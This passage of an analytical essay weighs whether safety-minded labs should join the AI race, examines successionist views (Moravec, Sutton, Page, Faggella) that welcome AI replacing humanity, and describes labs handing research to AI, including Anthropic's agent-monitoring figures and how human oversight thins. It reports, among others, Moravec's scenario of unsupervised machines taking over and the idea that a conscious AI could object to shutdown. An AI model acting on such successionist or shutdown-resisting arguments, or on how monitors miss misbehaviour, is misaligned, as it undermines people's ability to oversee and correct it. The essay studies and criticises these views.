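If the lab joins, a careful lab is 10 percentage points more likely to lead. The risk is 15 points lower when a careful lab leads, so joining lowers the total risk by a tenth of 15, or 1.5 points. Joining does more good than harm only if the extra speed adds less risk than that. In the last row it adds two points, so joining raises the total risk.

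Other changes matter as much. If careful labs carried a risk of 15% instead of 5%, joining would lower the total risk by only half a point, even if it didn't speed up the race. If the need to make money eroded the careful labs' standards until their risk passed 7.5%, the benefit would disappear. But the new lab might make its rivals safer by publishing safety methods that they adopt. If that took three points off the risk from a careless leader, the total would be 11.8% even with the faster race, and joining would again be better than staying out.

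Nobody knows how much safety-minded researchers improve safety or how much they speed up AI development, but Dafoe's interview suggests that both effects may be smaller than they look. Researchers worried about AGI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models safer to talk to and much easier to sell. Dafoe guesses that without any investment in safety, the market might have demanded a similar solution about two years later. If so, these researchers deserve less of both the credit for safer models and the blame for faster development. He still thinks safety research is a good bet, especially on problems that customers won't force companies to solve in time, such as a model that hides its faults.

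How much harm a lab does by speeding up AI development also depends on its position in the race. A commenter in an online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating the race. The commenter doubted that Anthropic had kept to this when it released Claude, and feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding each other up. A later critique, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, and then released models that the company itself described as frontier-advancing. The employee's remark is hearsay, and both writers are critics. But a lab that sets the pace is more responsible for acceleration than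 one that follows closely, so an argument that justifies building as a follower does not automatically apply to the leader.

### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Every row of the table is based on the assumption that some lab will lead the race, as is the word "regardless" in Anthropic's bet. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that the industry helps to make this assumption true. He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability" and writes that when executives say nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." In his account, investors put money into AI because AGI seems near, researchers join the labs because the future seems to be happening there, and governments hold off on regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research lose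 people and money, while AI advances quickly enough to make the prediction look like foresight.

Dafoe's account of competition gives this argument some support. He observes that wars are rare and that most of the pressure comes from people who expect them, just as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. But those expectations can be wrong. If a government believes its rival is racing towards superintelligence, it will start racing too, which gives the rival a reason to race even if it hadn't intended to.

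Taylor Dotson (2015), writing on the politics of innovation, noted that scholars had only recently begun to re-examine how people come to see a technology as unavoidable. Self-interest is part of the explanation. People who predict technology's future earn fees and book contracts, as MIT Technology Review pointed out, while their audience gets the comfort of thinking that the future is already decided. An engineer with doubts about the job can take the same comfort.

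O'Sullivan also mentions, against his own argument, that since at least the middle of the twentieth century researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. For most of that time, they lacked the computers to build it, however confident they were. Today's labs also have paying customers, who would keep buying help with their code even if everyone stopped believing in AGI. Belief in inevitability therefore probably affects the funding and pace of AI work more than whether companies build AI at all.

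Even so, a smaller effect could change the decision in the worked example. Suppose a coordinated slowdown would cut the risk to 4%. If the new lab stays out, governments have a 30% chance of arranging a slowdown, and the risk without one is 12.5%, so the total risk is just under 10%. If the lab joins without speeding up the race, the risk without a slowdown is only 11%. But if governments also conclude from its success that nobody can stop AI, and the chance of a slowdown falls to 10%, the total risk is 10.3%. Joining is then slightly worse, though it looked better when the only question was who would lead.

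O'Sullivan also claims that the talk of saving humanity was always about profit. The argument that someone else will build these systems anyway does suit companies that want to keep building, which is a reason to check it carefully. But people often sincerely believe what suits them, and the argument could still be correct.

### Replaceability as an excuse

Even if AI is coming whatever any one person does, that doesn't necessarily make helping to build it blameless. A hired killer can't defend himself by saying that the client had another killer ready, even if the victim would have died the same afternoon. Drago has this sort of excuse in mind when he coins "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved and who is damned before they are born. Mechanize does not quite fit the label, because it also argues at length that full automation would be good, which it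 would not need to do if inevitability were a sufficient excuse.

Someone who joins a lab to make the outcome less bad is less like the killer than like a doctor who stays at a brutal prison because her replacement would neglect the prisoners. The doctor's reason is good as long as she really does treat them better and does not otherwise help the prison to run. A safety researcher at a frontier lab can often claim to meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet because safer models sell better and the income pays for the next model. A researcher who works only on making models more capable needs a different defence, such as the benefits of AI or an unusually careful employer.

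Few researchers are perfectly replaceable. Drago cites Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to one researcher, who turned it down and accepted only after Meta reportedly added another half a billion. No company would pay that much for someone whose work the next applicant could do equally well. But the offer is an imperfect measure of how much one person speeds up AI, because Meta would partly be paying for an advantage over its rivals, and a researcher who moves between labs may add little to the field's overall progress.

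The effect of one ordinary staff member leaving is likely to be small but real. Suppose a researcher's work brings the next model forward by ten days, and the best available replacement would bring it forward by eight. Leaving then delays the model by two days. If a hundred people leave, the lab has to hire weaker replacements, and each departure delays the model more. A researcher can say "someone else would do it" only because enough other people are willing, and if they all refused together, the lab couldn't replace any of them.

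Defenders reply that no one can decide for all researchers, and that one person who resigns may only leave the work to someone less scrupulous. This is a fair answer for an individual. But someone who takes part only because others would carry on has good reason to support a rule that would stop everyone. Anthropic at least says that an effective slowdown would likely be good. Barnett and colleagues don't claim to regret the race, and would presumably oppose such a rule.

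### Why every lab can believe itself the careful one

O'Sullivan describes companies that each justify going faster by pointing to somebody worse. They warn that Chinese developers might build a badly aligned AGI first, that Meta might release powerful models without proper safeguards, or that some unknown group might make the next breakthrough. Every lab can find a rival that seems more reckless, because its staff know their own good intentions and internal arguments but see mostly the rival's products. Hiring makes this worse because people who distrust a lab's leaders tend not to join or stay, and those who remain can sincerely agree that they are the right people to build AGI.

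Dafoe explained his own move to DeepMind this way. He considers its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg exceptional for their concern with safety, breadth of view and wisdom. He had advised both informally before joining, so he had better evidence than most outsiders. He might also have been less likely to take the job if he had judged them differently. People at other labs presumably have similar reasons for trusting their leaders.

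Some lab must be the most careful and would be right to think so, but the argument for joining the race fails when equally careful labs all use it. Suppose four such labs enter, each believing it is keeping out a worse one, when each is actually taking the place of a lab just like itself. None of them makes the outcome safer, and if each adds two points of risk by speeding up the race, together they add eight.

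A lab can make this mistake sincerely, so outsiders need a way to check its opinion of itself. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that safety might be essentially unsolvable, in which case people must not build very advanced AI. It said that everyone should act as if this could be true until they had sufficient evidence that it was not. It also planned to let an independent organisation assess its models. Such an assessment is worth much more if the organisation can also decide what counts as sufficient evidence, because otherwise the lab still judges whether it is careful enough to continue.

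## Building a successor to humanity

A lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals still states the same goal as they do, a future that goes well for people. A small number of people in and around AI, known as successionists, would instead welcome AI replacing humanity, or at least accept it.

Their claims differ greatly in strength. Some mainly predict that AI will take over. Others think a takeover would be acceptable if the AI were good enough, others that it would be better than a human future, and others that it would be so much better that people should speed it up. The prediction alone doesn't support any of these judgments, but writers often move from the prediction to a judgment without saying so.

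### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its modern form in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people depend on two inheritances, their genes and the culture they store in brains, libraries and computers. Culture changes much faster than genes, but it has always needed human bodies to carry it. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he argued, culture will no longer need people, and human DNA will be "out of a job". Moravec called this a genetic takeover. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's review of the book, says it redraws the tree of life so that the main division is between organic and inorganic life instead of between plants and animals.

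Most of this is a forecast, but Moravec also approves of it, and his approval depends on calling the machines our children, so that their success is also ours. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile, he told Charles Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. But parents die of old age whatever their children do, whereas in the future Moravec described to Platt, the machines themselves end humanity.

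Moravec expected that by about 2040 robots would do every job better than people, and a tax on robot-run companies would support everyone from birth. Some companies would move factories and laboratories into space. Then one of these companies would go out of business and leave its research machines with nobody in charge. The machines would compete, copy themselves, turn the matter around them into better brains and spread back towards Earth. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He also thought the machines would be curious enough about their ancestors to recreate them in a simulation.

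In this story, AI replaces humanity because of a bankruptcy, without anyone deciding that it should. A year earlier, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec had explained how people could keep control for a time. They would reserve the vote for themselves, build robots that enjoy serving, write company law into the robots' software and have obedient companies suppress any that went rogue. In the same paper, he wrote that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, depending on your point of view.

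Platt doubted that Moravec could call his work free of manipulation. Moravec answered that researchers like him were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that progress happens to people in the way evolution does. When Platt asked about the rights of people who don't welcome this progress, Moravec said that they would get used to it, and ought to enjoy the enormous wealth it would bring. He added that nobody would force anything on anyone, because customers would choose each better robot for themselves. But if progress will continue whatever anyone does, the customers' choices hardly matter. Customers who buy a robot to clean the house also haven't agreed to what its descendants do in the asteroid belt.

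Platt wondered which came first, Moravec's wish to be more than human or his proof that it was a good idea. Moravec said that he had been obsessively committed to robots "for whatever neurotic reason" long before he was 30, and joked that his endorphin levels might have been wrong since infancy. He also found the prospect of ordinary human life continuing for thousands of years rather dull, and called it a soap opera. These unflattering remarks are fairly good evidence that his enthusiasm came before his argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The mathematician Roger Penrose called some of Moravec's ideas "horrific", and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

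### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton is the best-known AI researcher to defend succession today. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he works at the University of Alberta and at Keen Technologies, a start-up that aims to build AGI. In *AI Succession*, a keynote he gave at a conference in Shanghai in July 2023, he urged people to prepare for succession without fearing it. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that at a debate in Toronto two weeks earlier, Sutton argued that granting advanced AI autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary.

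He laid out the argument most plainly in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four premises:

1. Humanity has no single government or organisation in charge, and no agreement on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

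Sutton concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel probably conceded too much when he accepted Sutton's four premises and conclusion and argued only about how to feel about succession.

Governments can agree to forbid one thing even without a world government. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although they were enemies on nearly everything else. The claims about what researchers will achieve are hard to deny mainly because they have no deadline. Luke Drago made the same complaint about talk of inevitability in general.

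The link between intelligence and power is the most doubtful premise. Intelligence is a large part of why people dominate chimpanzees, but the most intelligent people seldom rule other people. Power also comes from wealth, office, weapons and numbers, and Sutton says later in the interview that ordinary citizens, himself included, don't have much control over their own countries. These examples don't refute him, because a superintelligence could exceed us by far more than a physicist exceeds a president. But the AI would also need its own aims and the freedom to pursue them. Moravec's robots are highly intelligent, but they are obedient and have no vote. Building such robots reliably is the problem of alignment. Perhaps nobody can solve it, but Sutton's premise assumes this without giving a reason.

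His conclusion also covers more outcomes than it seems to. His prediction would come true if people used AI to make themselves smarter and their enhanced grandchildren ran the world, but few would call that the end of humanity.

Sutton also gives reasons to think positively about succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building a mind would be a triumph of that effort. He also asks his listeners to take the universe's point of view. He divides its history into four great stages, in which stars, planets, life and finally designed beings appear. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, have intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designers who understood intelligence could change it much faster, and in more ways, than evolution does.

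Patel replied that people are about to give great power to entities they don't fully understand. This is a serious problem for Sutton, because the makers of today's models can't explain much of what goes on inside them, and training one is in some respects more like breeding an animal than designing a bridge. Sutton might answer that today's models aren't the successors he has in mind. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he contrasts today's AI, which learns from human data, with future AI that learns from its own experience. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, found it absurd for Sutton to claim that language models lack intelligence and goals. Even if Sutton is right, a system that spent years learning from its own experience would presumably be harder for people to understand than one that learned from their writing.

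Sutton also says "it's our choice" whether to see the AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as alien and be horrified. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, so kinship isn't a basis for deciding whether to hand over power. Sutton thinks a lot depends on how people feel about change, and he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel compared this to Russia under the last tsar, where someone who wanted change would still have been wise to ask what kind before joining a revolution. Sutton answered that people should avoid a sense of entitlement, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way they want. That seems right, but it applies at least as much to the people who build the superintelligence.

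So Sutton regards succession as inevitable and our attitude to it as a choice. In the abstract he says that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". But it doesn't follow that we should embrace something because it is inevitable. Death is inevitable too, and it makes sense to prepare for it and perhaps to stop dreading it, but hardly anyone concludes that it is good or ought to come sooner.

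### Free minds, descendants and worthy successors

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, has said almost nothing publicly about his view, which is known mainly from an argument he had with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday celebrations in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, a phrase that Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes from the book. According to Tegmark, Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking how he could be so confident that they wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and Page accused him of being a speciesist, someone who treats other beings as inferior because of what they are made of.

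This is one guest's memory of an argument at a party, and Page may have put his view more strongly than he would have in print. Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk has since given Page's attitude as a reason for co-founding OpenAI, which became a second company racing to build successor models.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and the author of *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of copied human minds, thinks people should regard AIs as descendants. He argues that much of what separates us from our distant ancestors is culture, which AIs will inherit. He also points out that values have always drifted. Most people's ancestors would have been appalled by how their descendants live, but few people today think those ancestors should have been able to prevent it. He suspects that fear of AI is largely fear of the future in general. His argument works well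 against freezing human values for ever, but it is weaker as a defence of AI. Human generations have all had human bodies, childhoods and a need for one another, which have limited how far their values could drift, and nobody knows what limits would apply to machines.

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who does market research on AI, goes further and says that the purpose of AGI should be to produce a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. His two main criteria are that the successor must be conscious and that it must have what he calls autopoiesis, the power to go on developing new abilities and kinds of experience. He considers an AI that meets neither criterion unworthy and doesn't want anyone to build it. He has said that his group, if anything, favours slowing down to make sure the direction is right. In *Humanity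 Never Had Control in the First Place*, he interviews Sutton and asks him what humanity should count as worthy, but Sutton's argument to Patel includes no such test.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, gave Faggella a milder answer. He described the successor as a wiser civilisation that has used AI to think better about what matters, and that could still include people, rather than a single machine that inherits the world. He has also argued in a series of essays that people can treat minds with unfamiliar values decently, and leave them room to live, without giving up everything to them. Whether his view counts as successionism is debatable, because a civilisation can become wiser without replacing anybody. But it does require people today to accept that wiser successors might reject some of their values.

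Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022, calls it a "meta-religion" of faith that the universe tends towards more intelligent systems. He wants people to speed this up by developing AI as fast as possible, and has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning living bodies.

A trend in the universe is a poor guide to what is valuable, even if the trend exists. *Alignment and succession*, a critique of successionism, argues against defining value by a mathematical quantity such as entropy (a measure of disorder) or Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that could produce a thing). A reader who replied agreed that such measures fail, since a uniform cloud of gas or a huge grid of random numbers could get the top score. But the reader also thought successionism could spread without any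 theory of value, because people may one day find that their own copy of some future Claude is kinder and more intelligent than anyone they know, and wish there were more of it.

### The New York symposium and the missing survey

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella asked the audience to imagine consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. He asked them to consider whether AI might carry the flame further, and they applauded loudly.

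Over drinks, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving, because people's writing had trained the AIs and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

The researcher's remark is the most direct evidence of successionism inside a major AI company, but it comes from one anonymous man speaking over cocktails, and nobody can ask him how seriously he meant it. His reasoning is also weak. Libraries contain a great deal of human writing too, but their survival would not console anyone for the loss of humanity.

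Samuel reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that shape American AI policy, and she concludes that the view is not a fringe one. But their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to say that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that the view is unusual elsewhere. Samuel also mentions the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who have publicly associated themselves with e/acc, though they may like its hostility to regulation more than its indifference to human bodies.

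The Wall Street Journal reported on the same subculture in 2025. According to Futurism, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and longtime critic of his industry's faith in machines, told the paper that some people regard a preference for humans over AI as "a reprehensible mind virus". He thought the believers were few but said they held very influential positions.

AI researcher Nina Panickssery, however, writes in *Why I am not a successionist* that a large fraction of people in AI safety would endorse an advanced and sufficiently aligned AI replacing humanity. This may not contradict Lanier, or Jasmine Sun, who found successionism rare among lab researchers. Panickssery is describing people who accept replacement by a superior being in principle, and many of them may be working to prevent any replacement that could actually happen.

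No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would welcome or accept a successor to humanity. Online guesses of 5% or 10% have no data behind them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that some people argue for getting rid of human beings altogether. He said he disagreed and that they could take a vote on it, then moved on.

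A useful survey would ask separately whether researchers think succession is likely, whether they would accept it only if humanity were dying out anyway, and whether they would prefer it to a thriving human future. A survey with a single question about "AI successors" would count all three groups as supporters. Panickssery herself agrees that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly certain.

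### Why the idea appeals

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people who work on AGI, or have friends who do, feel an uncomfortable conflict between that work and the harm it might cause, and that the conflict grows as AGI gets nearer. Kulveit thinks this helps spread any idea that lets them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history, with a good future ahead. Most adopt milder ideas, such as that the good guys had better build AGI first, or that the risk isn't so high. Successionism is less common, but it resolves the conflict very thoroughly by making the worst outcome the goal.

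Kulveit's explanation fits what people say about their work, but it is hard to test. It implies that successionism should be more common inside the labs than outside them and should be spreading as AGI approaches. Nobody can check either prediction without a survey. Moravec doesn't fit the explanation well, since he formed his view when AGI was decades away and there was little to feel guilty about. Kulveit would probably say that Moravec supplied an idea which later researchers found useful. The explanation also applies to Kulveit's own side, because people who warn of catastrophe can see themselves as heroes too.

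Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traced the appeal to older religious hopes. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he compared Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian writers who expected the end of the world. Those writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and looked forward to a new one in which the faithful would have perfect bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil complain of weak bodies and short lives, and expect machines to free the mind from both. In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Ruby Thelot quotes Geraci's description of the result as a "fantastic paradise" and sees the same dream in today's technologists.

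Moravec, who was brought up Catholic and rebelled, told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were not so different from those of early theologians. Platt thought the machine that loves humanity enough to recreate it was simply a god, except that people would build the first version. The comparison with religion fits Moravec and Verdon better than Hanson or Carlsmith, who don't promise anyone eternal life. It doesn't fit the researcher at the symposium very well either, because he was content for nobody to be saved, while religious believers usually hope to be saved themselves.

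### Whether a better mind deserves our place

Page's charge of speciesism gets its force from the animal-rights movement. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word in the 1970s to describe discounting an animal's suffering because of its species. He argued that a pig's pain matters as much as similar human pain, even though the pig is less intelligent. Anyone who accepts this should care about a conscious AI, but has no reason to value it more for being more intelligent. Successionists who use the word often want to rank beings by intelligence, which is much closer to what Singer opposed.

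Treating people unequally because of their intelligence would be monstrous, and almost nobody defends it. No one would empty Norway to make room for ten times as many people who were better at physics. A successionist may answer that the gap between people and a superintelligence is so much larger that it is a difference in kind, like the gap between people and insects. That may be right, but most of us think people matter more than insects because people have richer lives and care about their futures, and both would still be true after a superintelligence arrived.

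Panickssery argues from loyalty instead. She would rather our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if they do it more slowly and total happiness is lower. A parent who loves her own child more than a cleverer stranger, and wouldn't swap them, isn't prejudiced. Loyalty allows people to refuse to be replaced, though it wouldn't entitle them to torture conscious AIs or create them for a life of misery.

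Panickssery also mentions an objection, that anyone who is glad apes evolved into humans should be equally glad of a faster version of that process running on computers. But we are glad because the process produced us, and the apes might have felt differently.

Even someone who cares only about the total value in the universe would gain very little from humanity's disappearance. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so AI civilisations that filled the galaxy but left one star to people would give up at most a hundred-billionth of it. The cosmic argument is therefore quite a good reason to create happy artificial minds some day, but almost no reason to let them replace us. It also gives successionists a strong interest in alignment, since an AI that cared nothing for people might not leave them that star.

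### A successor that feels nothing

All these arguments depend on the AI being able to benefit. An AI that isn't conscious has no experiences, so people who locate value in experience would consider a galaxy full of such machines worth no more than an empty one. Faggella's first criterion is meant to rule out such a successor, but nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness.

Moravec thought a robot could be made to act as if it were conscious and to say that it was. Platt, describing this idea, asked how anyone could then prove otherwise. That uncertainty is a decent reason to treat such a robot kindly, because we would lose little if it turned out to feel nothing, but a bad reason to let it replace us, because we would then lose everything. Scott Alexander notes in *Should The Future Be Human?* that human consciousness seems closely tied to brain waves, and that existing AIs have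 nothing like them but may not need them. He would also be more willing to accept AI successors that were clearly separate individuals and cared about art and philosophy. An AI with almost any goal would study physics because it is useful, but it might have no reason to care about music.

Verdon's wish to develop AI as fast as possible is hard to justify on his own cosmic terms, unless he thinks the risks of waiting are very high or that the question of consciousness will never be answered. Suppose there is an even chance that the best available AI isn't conscious, and that a century of research could settle the matter. Handing over the future now would carry a 50% chance of losing everything people hoped to gain, while waiting would use up one century of the billions of years that the stars have left. Even if humanity ran a 0.1% risk of destroying itself every year, it would have about a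 90% chance of surviving the century.

### Who may decide

Companies that risk everyone's lives to find cures can at least say that the public would share the benefit. Successionists who accept human extinction can't say this to the people who would die, so their claim to act on others' behalf is weaker than Altman's or Amodei's, even though it needs to be stronger.

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. If he means it, it severely restricts what he recommends, because most people would surely refuse to be replaced. Succession could go ahead only in a form they accept, perhaps by enhancing themselves gradually or by living beside AIs that leave them alone. The biologist at the symposium, who expected only a select group to come through, evidently had no such restriction in mind.

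A successionist might reply that a vote among living humans is unfair because the future minds who would gain so much can't take part. Governments do sometimes act for people who aren't yet born, for instance by storing nuclear waste safely, but those people will exist in any case. A mind that nobody builds never exists to be deprived of life, and philosophers disagree about whether failing to create a happy being wrongs anyone. Even those who think it is a great loss rarely conclude that a few engineers may impose the creation of such minds on everyone else.

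Samuel's humanist reply challenges the idea of a cosmic point of view. Value, she writes, is "always value to someone", and people are valuable to themselves however they look from a cosmic perspective. But she doesn't want humanity to stay as it is. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo asks people to "remain profoundly human". She finds this insufficient because human beings have never stopped altering themselves; farming, for example, changed our jaws. She wants a humanism that specifies which changes to accept and which to refuse.

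Her argument works well against replacement, but it doesn't show that people should always come first. If value is value to someone, then a conscious AI's life would be valuable to that AI, and it could object to being shut down or replaced on the same grounds as we do.

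## Handing AI research over to AI by choice

Someone can want AI to take over AI research without wanting it to take over from humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI are both giving their models a growing share of their own research, and both say that people should decide how far this goes. Their reasons include faster science and the need to keep up with rivals. They also argue that people may be unable to make advanced AI safe without AI's help.

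### Tasks, direction and final authority

Handover starts with tasks, moves to the direction of research, and ends with final authority, which is the power to overrule the AI or switch it off. Directing research includes choosing experiments, deciding which results to believe, and deciding when to abandon an idea.

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress to an engineer's career. New engineers get instructions, such as to fix a broken export button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and choose the method themselves. In both stages someone else assigns the task, and only the most senior engineers decide what the team should build next. The comparison doesn't cover final authority, since even a senior engineer has a boss who can say no.

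People can also gradually lose final authority in practice before they formally give it up. A manager who has to approve 10,000 decisions in a morning is allowed to reject any of them, but has no time to find out which ones should be rejected.

### What Claude does at Anthropic

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

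Claude is also very good at running experiments towards a goal set by someone else. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so this doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

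There is much less evidence on how well AI can choose the direction of research. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong approach. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

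But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers make a strong move four times out of five, a model with these scores would win only about 29% of comparisons overall. It would give useful second opinions, but a lab would do worse if it let the model make the decisions.

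Anthropic accepts that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, but doubts that this will hold back progress much. It argues that most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. But it also says its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. When experiments are easy to run and ideas are plentiful, a lab's choice among them matters more, so the work still left to people may be more important than its size suggests.

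Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, which could mean that the technology may fall short or that people may decide against it. Its report describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls for lack of chips, electricity or some new idea, which Anthropic thinks unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, and Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading here. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. The report does not include a future in which AI systems could build their successors but people refuse to let them. Anthropic discusses a slowdown separately, and would expect to join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also suggests that in the third future the models might be wise enough to halt development themselves, but if people were relying on that, they would already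 have handed over much of their authority.

### What "leads" means

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduces a prototype R&D Automation Index based on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and none of it has reached level 5.

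Claude therefore "leads" work that a person has asked for and continues to supervise. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, uses "drives", which makes it even easier to imagine Claude deciding what Anthropic should study. A lab could reach 100% at level 4 while people still chose every project.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A model might overrate work like its own, or accept an engineer's exaggerated claim in a chat channel. A constant error would affect both the February and August figures, so the rise is probably more reliable than the exact level. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside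 the company and monitor figures like these, which should help if they can inspect the records themselves.

Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its agents, which are copies of Claude that carry out long jobs on their own. In August, about 30,000 were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checks every action before an agent takes it. That month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand, for more automated review. About 50 a week go to a person.

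These figures imply that the agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and that this system sends people about one in every one to two million of them. Engineers also look at the work of agents they started themselves, so total human checking is greater. But the people at Anthropic who can stop an agent now depend mostly on automated alerts to know when they should. The low rate of blocked decisions is hard to interpret, because either well-behaved agents or a poor monitor would produce it.

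### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI has gone further by setting dates. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI systems working at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and more advanced AI researchers by March 2028. The Information called automated research the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) says the company has, by its own measurements, reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by its research staff. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay.

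The interns still need a lot of help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. OpenAI says people "still set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. To see what its staff delegate, OpenAI sorted the agents' output into stages of research, such as deciding what to work on, building code and analysing results. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. That fraction may understate how much planning staff delegate, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and an agent could redirect a month of work in one sentence.

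OpenAI wants to have a system by 2028 that would do more than an intern. Fortune (2026) says the system could set its own research questions, while OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. Both descriptions can be accurate, in which case OpenAI would be handing over much of the direction of research while keeping final authority.

| Step | Anthropic in 2026 | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
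| Tasks | Mostly handed over in coding; Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | Agents do well-defined research tasks, often with help |
| Direction | People choose the problems; Claude increasingly suggests next steps | People set priorities; a system that sets its own questions is the goal for March 2028 |
| Final authority | People keep it, with mostly automated monitoring | People keep it, and used it to pause some training in the summer |

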